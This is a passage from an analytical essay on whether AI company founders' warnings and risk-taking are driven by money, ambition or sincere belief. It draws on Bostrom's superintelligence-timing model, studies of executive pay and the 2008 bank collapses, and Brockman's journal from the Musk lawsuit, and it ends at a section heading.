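Most large technology companies evidently don't think that warning of AI catastrophe is good for business. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed their leaders' statements in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only one of their current heads who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, without any apocalyptic marketing from Jensen Huang.

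Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such warnings were bad for business. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This comparison isn't decisive, because the companies make money in different ways. Nvidia supplies chips to everybody, and Meta was giving its models away, so limits on powerful models could hurt them while helping OpenAI. A commenter on Lovely's article suggested that market strategy might explain much of the disagreement among executives.

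Changes in what the same people say over time are better evidence. Lovely found that Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman's September 2024 essay mentioned only one specific downside, disruption to jobs. A month later, Amodei published 14,000 words about how good the world could become. If fear sold AI, they should have warned more as they raised more money. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation made them quieter about the dangers, though he allows that they may have changed their minds.

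Soares and Yudkowsky write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that when Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and several other concerns but didn't mention the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015. If he had been trying to frighten lawmakers into protecting his company, he would surely have brought it up.

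But Lovely's evidence stops in 2024, and by September 2026 both men were warning again, with Anthropic about to sell shares. A sceptic could say that both the warnings and the reassurances are marketing, used when it helps to look responsible or safe, but then nothing the two men said could count as evidence against this explanation.

### Were they worried before they had anything to sell?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says that these theories about the companies' motives are clearly false, partly because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best example is Amodei, who took part in a long discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei told the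 *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worried about competition between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is much the same position he took in 2026.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about why he voices them now, because a belief he held sincerely in 2013 could also be commercially useful in 2026. Altman's early statements are even harder to interpret. He had no AI products to sell when he gave his 2015 warning, but that year he was helping to set up OpenAI as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely. A warning could attract donors and idealistic researchers.

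Alexander's other main reply is that people without a company to promote are just as worried. He names Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Yoshua Bengio. He slightly overstates his case when he says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Still, Hinton's warnings became much louder after he left, which is hard to explain if he was advertising Google's products. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

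A few famous people could be unrepresentative, so surveys of ordinary researchers are more useful. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought that safety research should get more priority, Alexander reports. In the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

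Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% is not unusual among AI researchers, so a leader who quotes it isn't exaggerating by the field's standards. Alexander says that most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which makes it hard to explain their answers as marketing.

The survey has limits. Its estimates cover more than extinction, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. In the 2023 survey, most of the groups that could be compared responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Her article on founders' incentives shows that she isn't neutral about the danger,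 though the estimates came from the respondents. Researchers also have no better way of estimating the chance of extinction than executives do, so their answers show that the worry is common but don't establish that 10% is right.

### A warning can be sincere and useful

In Andreessen's account of Baptists and Bootleggers, one person can be both. Suppose a chief executive honestly thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster and that licences would reduce it. If the licences also keep out his competitors, he benefits whether or not he wanted to. Showing that he feared disaster before he founded the company would show that he didn't invent the fear to help it, but not that a disinterested person would choose the rules he proposes. Settling that question requires examining the rules.

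Soares and Yudkowsky draw a similar distinction between the executives and the technology. They argue that whether talking about danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger exists. Kate Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies.

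If Alexander is right that the leaders mean their warnings, they lose one excuse. An executive who exaggerated the danger to impress investors would be dishonest, but he wouldn't be knowingly gambling with other people's lives, because he wouldn't believe his own warning. Leaders who do believe their warnings have to answer Baker's question about why the fertilizer company is still making fertilizer.

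Baker's comparison is too simple, because his company knows that its product causes cancer, while AI leaders describe a chance of disaster alongside possible enormous benefits. They can also say that other companies would keep building AI if theirs closed. But those are arguments for building AI despite the danger, and having warned everybody first doesn't make them any stronger.

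## Does facing the same danger make founders careful?

Unlike the owner of Dean Baker's imaginary fertilizer company, who could stay away from his own product, an AI founder couldn't escape a catastrophe that killed everyone, and neither could his children. This is reassuring because the founder, like a pilot on the plane with his passengers, has a personal reason to avoid disaster.

Facing the same danger gives a founder some reason to be careful, but the earlier arithmetic showed that he would still run a sizeable risk for a large enough private gain. That arithmetic also left out the fact that he has only a few decades to live even if he holds back. If he believes that superintelligence could cure ageing, holding back may seem more dangerous to him than going ahead.

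### Surgery instead of roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have made. A patient who would die without the operation may reasonably accept a high chance of dying during it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

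He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If superintelligence cured ageing, Bostrom assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

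(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true at any risk below 97%. This is the risk threshold from earlier, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. He has said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as a possible part of a fuller view, and he writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But a founder who cared only about his own survival and believed these numbers would have very little reason to hold back.

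### How long a selfish person would wait

A founder can also wait while researchers make the system safer, though he might die before it is ready. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. Let p be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe, and let that chance fall at a rate of k a year as safety research advances. Let m be his yearly chance of dying of something else.

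Another year of waiting removes about k × p of danger. It also brings a chance m of dying first, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a chance of 1 − p. Waiting therefore pays as long as

k × p > m × (1 − p)

and stops paying when the danger has fallen to

p = m / (m + k)

The best time to launch depends on whose risk of death m represents. For someone who wants humanity to survive, m is the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out. If that chance is 0.1% and the danger from AI falls at 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to about 1%. For someone who cares only about his own survival, m is his own yearly chance of dying. If that is 1%, roughly the figure for an American man of about sixty, he would launch when the danger has fallen to about 9%.

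If the danger started at 20%, the top of Musk's range, the selfish man would wait about eight years and somebody acting for humanity would wait about thirty. Fear of his own death makes him careful, but not nearly careful enough for everyone else, because humanity can wait much longer than he can.

The model becomes more alarming if the founder wants to be the one who builds superintelligence, since a rival could take that chance from him while he is still alive. Suppose rivals have a 30% chance of overtaking him each year, and being first is all he cares about. Then m is 31%, and he would launch at a danger of 76%. Hardly anyone has such a simple motive, but the example shows how a race could outweigh the caution that comes from sharing the danger.

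Safety research can also bring a launch forward. If a new technique cut the danger from 15% to 8%, the selfish man would launch immediately, at about eight times the danger that somebody acting for humanity would accept. Without it, he would wait about five years for the danger to fall to 9%, and a government might stop him during that time.

### What discounting and caution do to the delay

Bostrom's own model works in much the same way, but it also counts the years people live before the launch. It gives everyone a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. These are some of the results when safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year:

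| What people are assumed to value | Danger starts at 5% | Danger starts at 20% | Danger starts at 50% | Danger starts at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Later years less, but life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
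| The same, with each extra year of life adding less than the one before | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while the risk of dying in the launch is close. A better life after the launch shortens the delay. Ten more years matter more to somebody with 30 years left than to somebody with 1,390, and this diminishing value makes people more cautious. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining life and dying immediately.

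Under the assumptions in the last row, the danger at launch is between 18% and 22% whenever it starts at 20% or more. This is slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of death in a round of Russian roulette, though Bostrom may be right that surgery is the better comparison for what people stand to gain.

The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people who value every year equally should launch at once. If they discount later years by 3%, they should wait 29 years. Nobody knows how fast the danger from superintelligence would fall, so a founder could choose plausible numbers to justify either going ahead or stopping, whichever he already preferred.

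Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he favours building quickly and then pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the danger starts at 20%. The best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

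A founder who followed this plan would look reckless until the end. He could pause for that long only if he were more than a year ahead of his rivals or they agreed to pause too. Bostrom says that today's leads are a few months. He also warns that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Who has reason to hurry

If AI gives everyone alive another thousand years, a founder's shares hardly affect the risk he will take. In the earlier example, success was worth a quarter of the founder's remaining life to him, which is ten years here. Adding those ten years to the 1,360 that everyone gains raises the highest risk he would accept from 97.14% to 97.16%. Founders and other living people would then want to take almost the same risks. Their interests would conflict with those of future generations, who might never exist, and of living people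 who care about something more than how long they live.

But this agreement depends on everyone getting the treatment. An ordinary person with only a 1% chance of receiving it would accept at most about a 25% risk, while a founder sure to receive it would still accept 97%. Some critics also fear that the people who control superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps in ways worse than death. If so, a longer life might not benefit those without power.

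Even if everyone benefited equally, they would disagree about timing. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while healthy and comfortable people should prefer delay. Under Binder's rule, if the danger falls by 10% a year, someone in his late eighties with a 10% yearly chance of dying would launch once the danger fell to 50%. A healthy 40-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying would wait until it fell to 2%, though his limit would rise as he aged.

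Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are in their early forties and can afford the best medical care in the world. By Bostrom's reasoning, they should be less eager to launch than most people over sixty. Their wealth makes extra centuries more enjoyable, but it does the same for the decades they would be risking, so it gives them no special reason to rush. In a footnote, Bostrom also worries that if the people with influence over deployment are never very old or very sick, they might keep postponing the launch, although competition would probably prevent this.

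The wish for a longer life therefore poorly explains why a rich founder would move faster than the public wants. Bostrom mentions better explanations in passing: some people might have "idiosyncratic reasons (e.g. glory, profit, influence)" for speeding up AI. He accepts that people who take part in a successful launch might gain far more profit and glory than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper, so his models can't be used to estimate how much such rewards matter.

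Old and sick people may also be less willing to accept a dangerous launch than Bostrom's model implies. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value being alive, but it also suggests that most of these patients didn't think they had little to lose.

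### What leaders have said about living longer

Musk has talked about wanting to be alive for superintelligence, though not about using it to live longer. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 chatbot in July 2025, he predicted that an intelligence far greater than our own would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be. "Even if it wasn't going to be good," he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Hetzner (2025) reported the remark in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, along with Musk's admission that the speed of progress was in some ways "a little terrifying".

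Musk didn't say he would make a catastrophe more likely in order to watch it. The month before, he had said that AI was happening with or without him, and someone who believes that can hope to see the result without thinking he is causing it. But a person who really wanted to see the result, even if it was bad, would get something he wanted from a bad outcome, so the fear of dying in it would restrain him less. One remark at a product launch is weak evidence of what Musk would risk.

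Other leaders have shown more direct interest in extending life. Altman told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as built around the idea of a century of scientific progress in a decade. Bostrom cites the same essay when he discusses cures for disease and ageing.

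None of this shows why either man builds AI, since nearly everybody would like better medicine. Altman's investment even points to a safer way to get it. In Bostrom's model, a breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer before launching superintelligence. He says that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they could postpone the launch for 50 years and face a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. Someone who wanted only to live longer should be pleased if the breakthrough came before superintelligence.

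Several readers complained that Bostrom didn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is and that he left out preserving bodies or brains for later revival. He replied that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that longevity research has been slow and very few people choose to be preserved.

### Whose interests the calculation leaves out

Häggström regards Bostrom's paper as reckless. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was crazy and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. If he is right, a founder who used Bostrom's numbers to speak for the public would be replacing people's wishes with his own theory of what is good for them.

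Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk his own life in an operation, but a founder who launched superintelligence would be making that decision for eight billion people. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of them to agree. When a reader raised a similar objection online, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it, and that the real decision would probably come from processes that are not morally ideal. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a founder the right to act on the result for everybody else.

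The most heated dispute is over future generations. One critic said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now, or even on foreigners alive today, so they usually consider fewer people's interests than he does. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. Almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. The critic's argument is stronger, because Bostrom has shown only that people discount the distant future, and he would need to show that they wouldn't mind human extinction.

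A founder who cares even modestly about future generations has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's basic model implies. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in that model launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of his life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait nearly 22 years, until the risk is about 16%.

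Another reader noticed that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Most of us would call the killing monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had calculated when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance. That distinction excuses a bystander who fails to stop AI more than it excuses a founder who launches it.

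Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the paper's conclusions by presenting them as only the implications of one ethical view. Bostrom has conceded that people may well quote the argument without its qualifications, but he defends exploring what each serious ethical view implies, as he did in earlier papers that gave enormous weight to future generations. Philosophers normally work this way, but a phrase like "risky surgery" is much easier to remember than the warning that the calculation ignores everyone who might be born later.

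Häggström is especially worried that reading Bostrom would encourage Amodei, whom he describes as highly motivated to press ahead, "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives". Häggström is guessing at Amodei's motives, and Amodei has since called for a slower pace and delayed training a model. Häggström also makes a more general point that doesn't depend on this guess, which is that very intelligent people can still reason their way to the conclusion they want.

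## Do pay and ambition change how executives judge risk?

Older industries offer better evidence than frontier AI companies on whether clever people come to believe whatever benefits them financially. In older industries, researchers can compare hundreds of executives who faced similar dangers with different amounts at stake, whereas frontier AI companies are too few and too young to settle the question. Some studies examine what executives did, and others examine what they believed.

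### What options did to cautious managers

A share option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at today's price of $50, and must choose between a safe plan that keeps the price there and a gamble that is equally likely to send it to $70 or $30. Under either plan, a share is worth $50 on average. The executive makes nothing from the safe plan, but the gamble earns him $20 a share if it works and costs him nothing if it fails, so he gains an average of $10 a share by gambling.

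Options can also make an executive more cautious. If the stock price has climbed to $100, his options are valuable and he will want to protect that value, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. So we can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

Researchers have known for decades that companies whose executives hold more options tend to take more risk. But this correlation doesn't show that options cause the risk-taking, because a company in a risky business may grant options to encourage a nervous manager to accept risks. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) avoids this problem by studying a danger that nobody had planned for. When the US government adds a chemical to its list of carcinogens, companies whose workers have already handled it face lawsuits and new regulations. The typical liability is around 5% of a company's assets.

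The study compared 143 companies in industries where at least 5% of workers had contact with a newly listed chemical with 341 companies in similar industries without such exposure. The chemicals were listed in 1985, 1989, 1991, 2000 and 2004. The executives already held their options when the chemicals were listed, so the listings couldn't have determined how many options they had.

The variance of share returns, a measure of how much a share price fluctuates, rose by about 0.10 at the exposed companies, almost half the sample average. It rose by a further 0.05 where the chief executive's potential gain from volatility was one standard deviation higher. Executives with more to gain cut borrowing and research spending less than others did and built up smaller cash reserves. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business to spread the risk. The results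 are statistically strong for cash, research and acquisitions, but weaker for variance and borrowing.

Critics of AI founders would expect this kind of pattern, since similar leaders with more to gain from risk accepted more of it. But ordinary shareholdings had the opposite effect. Executives whose wealth depended more on the share price reduced borrowing more and saved more cash. AI founders hold mostly shares, so this result suggests that they would be careful. That inference applies better to a trillion-dollar company, though, than to a new start-up, whose shares will probably end up worth either nothing or a fortune and so behave much like options.

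The study measured financial risk, not danger to workers, who had already handled the chemicals. An executive who kept funding research instead of buying an unrelated business may have served shareholders well, because share prices tended to fall when companies announced that kind of expansion. Gormley and colleagues also cannot completely rule out that bold executives choose companies that pay in options, though their results held after they allowed for age, time in the job and the company's risk of bankruptcy. Economists still disagree about how strongly options affect risk-taking.

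Chief executives of exposed companies quickly protected themselves. In the year of a listing, they cashed in about $2 million more of their options than chief executives of similar companies, and about $1 million more the year after. Boards made new pay awards less sensitive to the share price, but executives held so many older shares and options that their overall exposure to the share price did not clearly fall for at least four years.

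### Two accounts of the bank collapses

The financial crisis of 2008 is a closer parallel to AI, because the banks' losses spread to people who hadn't agreed to the risk. Some commentators argued afterwards that pay couldn't be to blame, since the executives had lost fortunes too. Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, held about 10.8 million of the bank's shares in January 2008. They would have been worth $931 million at the peak share price, but became worthless when the bank went bankrupt that September.

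In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) tested this argument by adding up what the top five executives at Lehman and the top five at Bear Stearns had taken out of their banks since 2000. Bear Stearns had sold itself to JPMorgan in March 2008.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (January 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
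| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their stock throughout lost most of their money. The banks had paid the executives bonuses for record profits, and the executives kept those bonuses after the banks went on to make huge losses.

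An executive in this position can have a reason to risk a collapse even if he doesn't expect one. Suppose a dangerous strategy lets him take out an extra $30 million a year, but has a 10% chance each year of wiping out $200 million of his shares. His expected loss is $20 million a year, which is less than the $30 million he gains. These figures are invented and leave out the pay he would lose with his job, but they show how someone could lose a fortune in a crash and still have had good selfish reasons to run the risk.

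Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim that this happened. The executives could have sold far more stock in 2007 and didn't, so they evidently didn't think a collapse was close. If they saw no danger at all, they would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examines 95 banks. If badly designed pay caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth in the company should have done better. At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held $35.6 million of shares and options in his bank, more than eight times his annual pay.

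Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse between July 2007 and December 2008 if their chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price. When the amount a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise was one standard deviation higher, the bank's return was 9.6 percentage points lower. The result held without investment banks, so Lehman and Bear Stearns don't explain it. It was not significant when they measured the chief executive's stake as a percentage of the company instead of in dollars. Banks that gave their chief executives more options or larger cash bonuses did no worse than others after accounting for differences such as size.

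Chief executives did not sell off their shares before or during the crisis, and many suffered enormous losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives most likely took risks they believed were good for shareholders, but turned out to be wrong.

The two papers support different explanations mainly because they look at different parts of the same fortunes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimate that Fuld had $911.5 million in Lehman at the end of 2006, which suggests that he made an honest mistake. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that he took out about $523 million between 2000 and 2008, which gave him a reason to be reckless. Neither figure settles what he was thinking. Even if he had privately given Lehman a 5% chance of ruin each year, he might have kept his shares if he expected them to do well otherwise.

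Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is also less comforting for the public than for bankers, because a chief executive whose interests match his shareholders' has little reason to care about losses that fall on taxpayers or the rest of the economy. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that serving shareholders can conflict with keeping the financial system stable. Their evidence from banks doesn't support the hope that a founder's large stake in his company will make him careful on everybody else's behalf.

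### Did the people selling mortgages believe in them?

Share sales are indirect evidence of what bankers believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used more personal evidence, the home purchases and sales of people in the mortgage business. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced these people's transactions through public records. Most were middle managers who traded or issued securities made from bundles of mortgages. If they knew a crash was coming, they should have sold property before 2007, or at least avoided buying more.

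"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" found that mid-level managers in securitised finance neither timed the housing market nor were cautious when buying and selling their own homes. During the boom of 2004 to 2006 they bought second homes and swapped their homes for more expensive ones. Their property did significantly worse than that of financial analysts who covered other industries and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. Managers whose firms did badly in the crisis did particularly badly with their own homes.

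Large bonuses could explain some of the buying, but the analysts used for comparison worked for similar firms and probably had good years too. The managers might also have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders. And owning a home was different from holding the risky mortgages they were packaging for investors. Still, it is hard to believe that many of them secretly expected a national housing crash while they were buying second homes.

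This is good evidence of sincere error, but it doesn't show that their jobs caused it. People who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, just as AI optimists may be more likely to found AI companies. To separate the effect of the job from prior optimism, researchers have to randomly assign who gets a stake.

In an experiment in the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man wanted $100,000. One person in each pair played the injured man and the other played the defendant. Both had to guess what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and then try to agree on a settlement. Despite the reward, those playing the injured man guessed higher than those playing the defendant.

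When people learned their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The simplest explanation is that people read evidence differently, without noticing, once they know which answer would suit them. An AI researcher who studies a safety report after accepting equity is in a similar position to someone who knew his role before reading. But the experiment used small sums and a single legal dispute, and we can't infer from it how far a founder's estimate of extinction risk would move.

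### Overconfident executives and founders

Some leaders may underrate danger because of their temperament, whatever their pay. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives by looking at how they handled their stock options. An executive's job and reputation already depend on his company, so once his options are very valuable, he should usually cash some in and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed those who kept holding them as overconfident. These executives had about 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than others. On average, they earned no more by holding their options than they would have by selling and buying an index fund, which suggests they weren't holding on because they knew good news was coming.

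Many of the bank chief executives whom Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied held options in 2006 that they could have cashed in. They point to this as evidence that the executives didn't foresee a crash. It could also be a sign of overconfidence, although Fahlenbrach and Stulz didn't apply Malmendier and Tate's test for it.

Founders seem to be even more optimistic. In 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of nearly 3,000 new business owners in the United States. 81% of the owners put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Most of these businesses were small and ordinary, and the owners were judging their commercial prospects, not a danger to other people.

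AI leaders don't quite match this description, since a typical overconfident founder wouldn't announce a 25% chance of things going really badly. But an AI leader might accept that AI is very dangerous in general and still overrate his own company's ability to make it safe. In the race model described earlier, that belief makes a leader race harder.

### Why it matters which story is true

The founder described earlier gains 25 from success and loses 100 in a catastrophe, so he will accept a risk of up to 20%. If the real risk is 10% and he knows it, he goes ahead. If the catastrophe would leave him alive and the courts working, a rule that raised his loss from 100 to 400 would lower the highest risk he will accept to 25/425, or about 6%, and he would stop.

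Suppose he has persuaded himself that the risk is only 1%. The same rule has no effect on him, because 1% is well below 6%. To stop him, the rule would have to raise his loss above 2,475, almost 25 times his original loss. A rule that recovered past bonuses after a disaster would have the same weakness.

Pay could still matter to the second founder if it helped persuade him. The lawsuit experiment suggests that removing someone's stake before he looks at the evidence might make his judgement more accurate. Threatening him with a larger loss afterwards might not help, and could even give him another motive to believe that all is well. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other. For example, a lender who gains little from checking borrowers will check even less if he thinks house prices can never fall.

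### How far bankers resemble AI leaders

Banks fail often enough for researchers to study the failures. By the end of 2008, 12 of the 95 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had been acquired, and six had gone bankrupt or lost their stock market listing. Researchers have no comparable sample of AI catastrophes, and no one would survive an extinction to study it.

The methods that reveal what bankers believed also work badly for extinction. A banker who expected a crash could sell his shares and keep the cash, but if an AI founder expected everyone to die, he would expect the cash to end up as worthless as the shares. Selling early would help him only if the disaster were survivable or far enough away that he could enjoy the money first. A founder's decision to keep his shares is therefore some evidence that he expects his company to prosper, but almost no evidence that he expects humanity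 to survive.

For the median bank chief executive in 2006, a 1% rise in the bank's share price was worth about $500,000. At Anthropic's offer price, a 1% rise in its shares would be worth about $197 million to Dario Amodei, nearly 400 times as much, before any gifts to charity. Extra money matters less to someone who is already very rich, so the results for bankers may not hold for a stake that large. The studies also don't measure the desire for control or a place in history, which may matter more to AI founders than money does.

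Finally, several AI leaders say, in effect, that they are developing AI to protect the world from worse developers. Bankers seldom made a similar claim about packaging mortgages. If the AI leaders mean it, changes to their pay may affect them less than they would affect a banker. But a sincere sense of mission can also make self-serving judgement harder to notice, because the founder believes that the choice that benefits him is also the right one.

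## What the record shows about AI leaders' motives

A leader who wants money can give the same speech as one who wants to protect the world. Private notes are better evidence of motive because the writer usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. Sworn testimony is also better because lying under oath is a crime. Personal sacrifices can be better still, but only if a selfish person would be much less likely to make them.

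Suppose an AI leader is equally likely to be selfish or public-spirited. If 80% of public-spirited leaders would delay a dangerous product, and 60% of selfish ones would too because they fear a scandal, then a delay raises the chance that the leader is public-spirited only from 50% to 57%. If 20% of public-spirited leaders would give up a fortune over safety, but only 2% of selfish ones would, then giving it up raises the chance from 50% to 91%. Keeping the fortune lowers it only to 45%, because most public-spirited leaders would keep the money too. These percentages are invented, but they show why we can learn a lot about a leader's motives from a resignation and very little from a decision to stay.

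### What Brockman wrote in 2017

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, produced some of the most revealing private documents. Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years as a non-profit. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and asked the court to undo its conversion into a business and remove both men from their jobs.

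The most damaging document was Brockman's journal. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about OpenAI's future, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a business with a stated public purpose). Days later he added, "It would be nice to be making the billions". According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), the judge quoted the journal in her January order sending the case to trial.

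Brockman says Musk's side picked the entries selectively. He told the court, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He also testified that when he received his stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would succeed financially. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether a stake of nearly $30 billion contradicted his duty to humanity. Brockman said it did not, because OpenAI had developed "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history".

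That claim has some substance. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion after the company's 2025 restructuring, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Molo also asked why Brockman hadn't donated most of his own stake to the foundation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The question was fair, since Brockman had about thirty times the sum he wrote about in 2017, but very few people with a fortune in shares could answer it well.

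The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about money when he and his colleagues were deciding what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the published entries are about who would own and run OpenAI, not whether a system was safe enough to release. Wanting a billion dollars doesn't rule out testing products carefully. Musk's lawyers treated the November entry as proof that Brockman was planning to deceive their client, but he may have written it because he didn't want to make a promise he might break.

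### What Musk wanted

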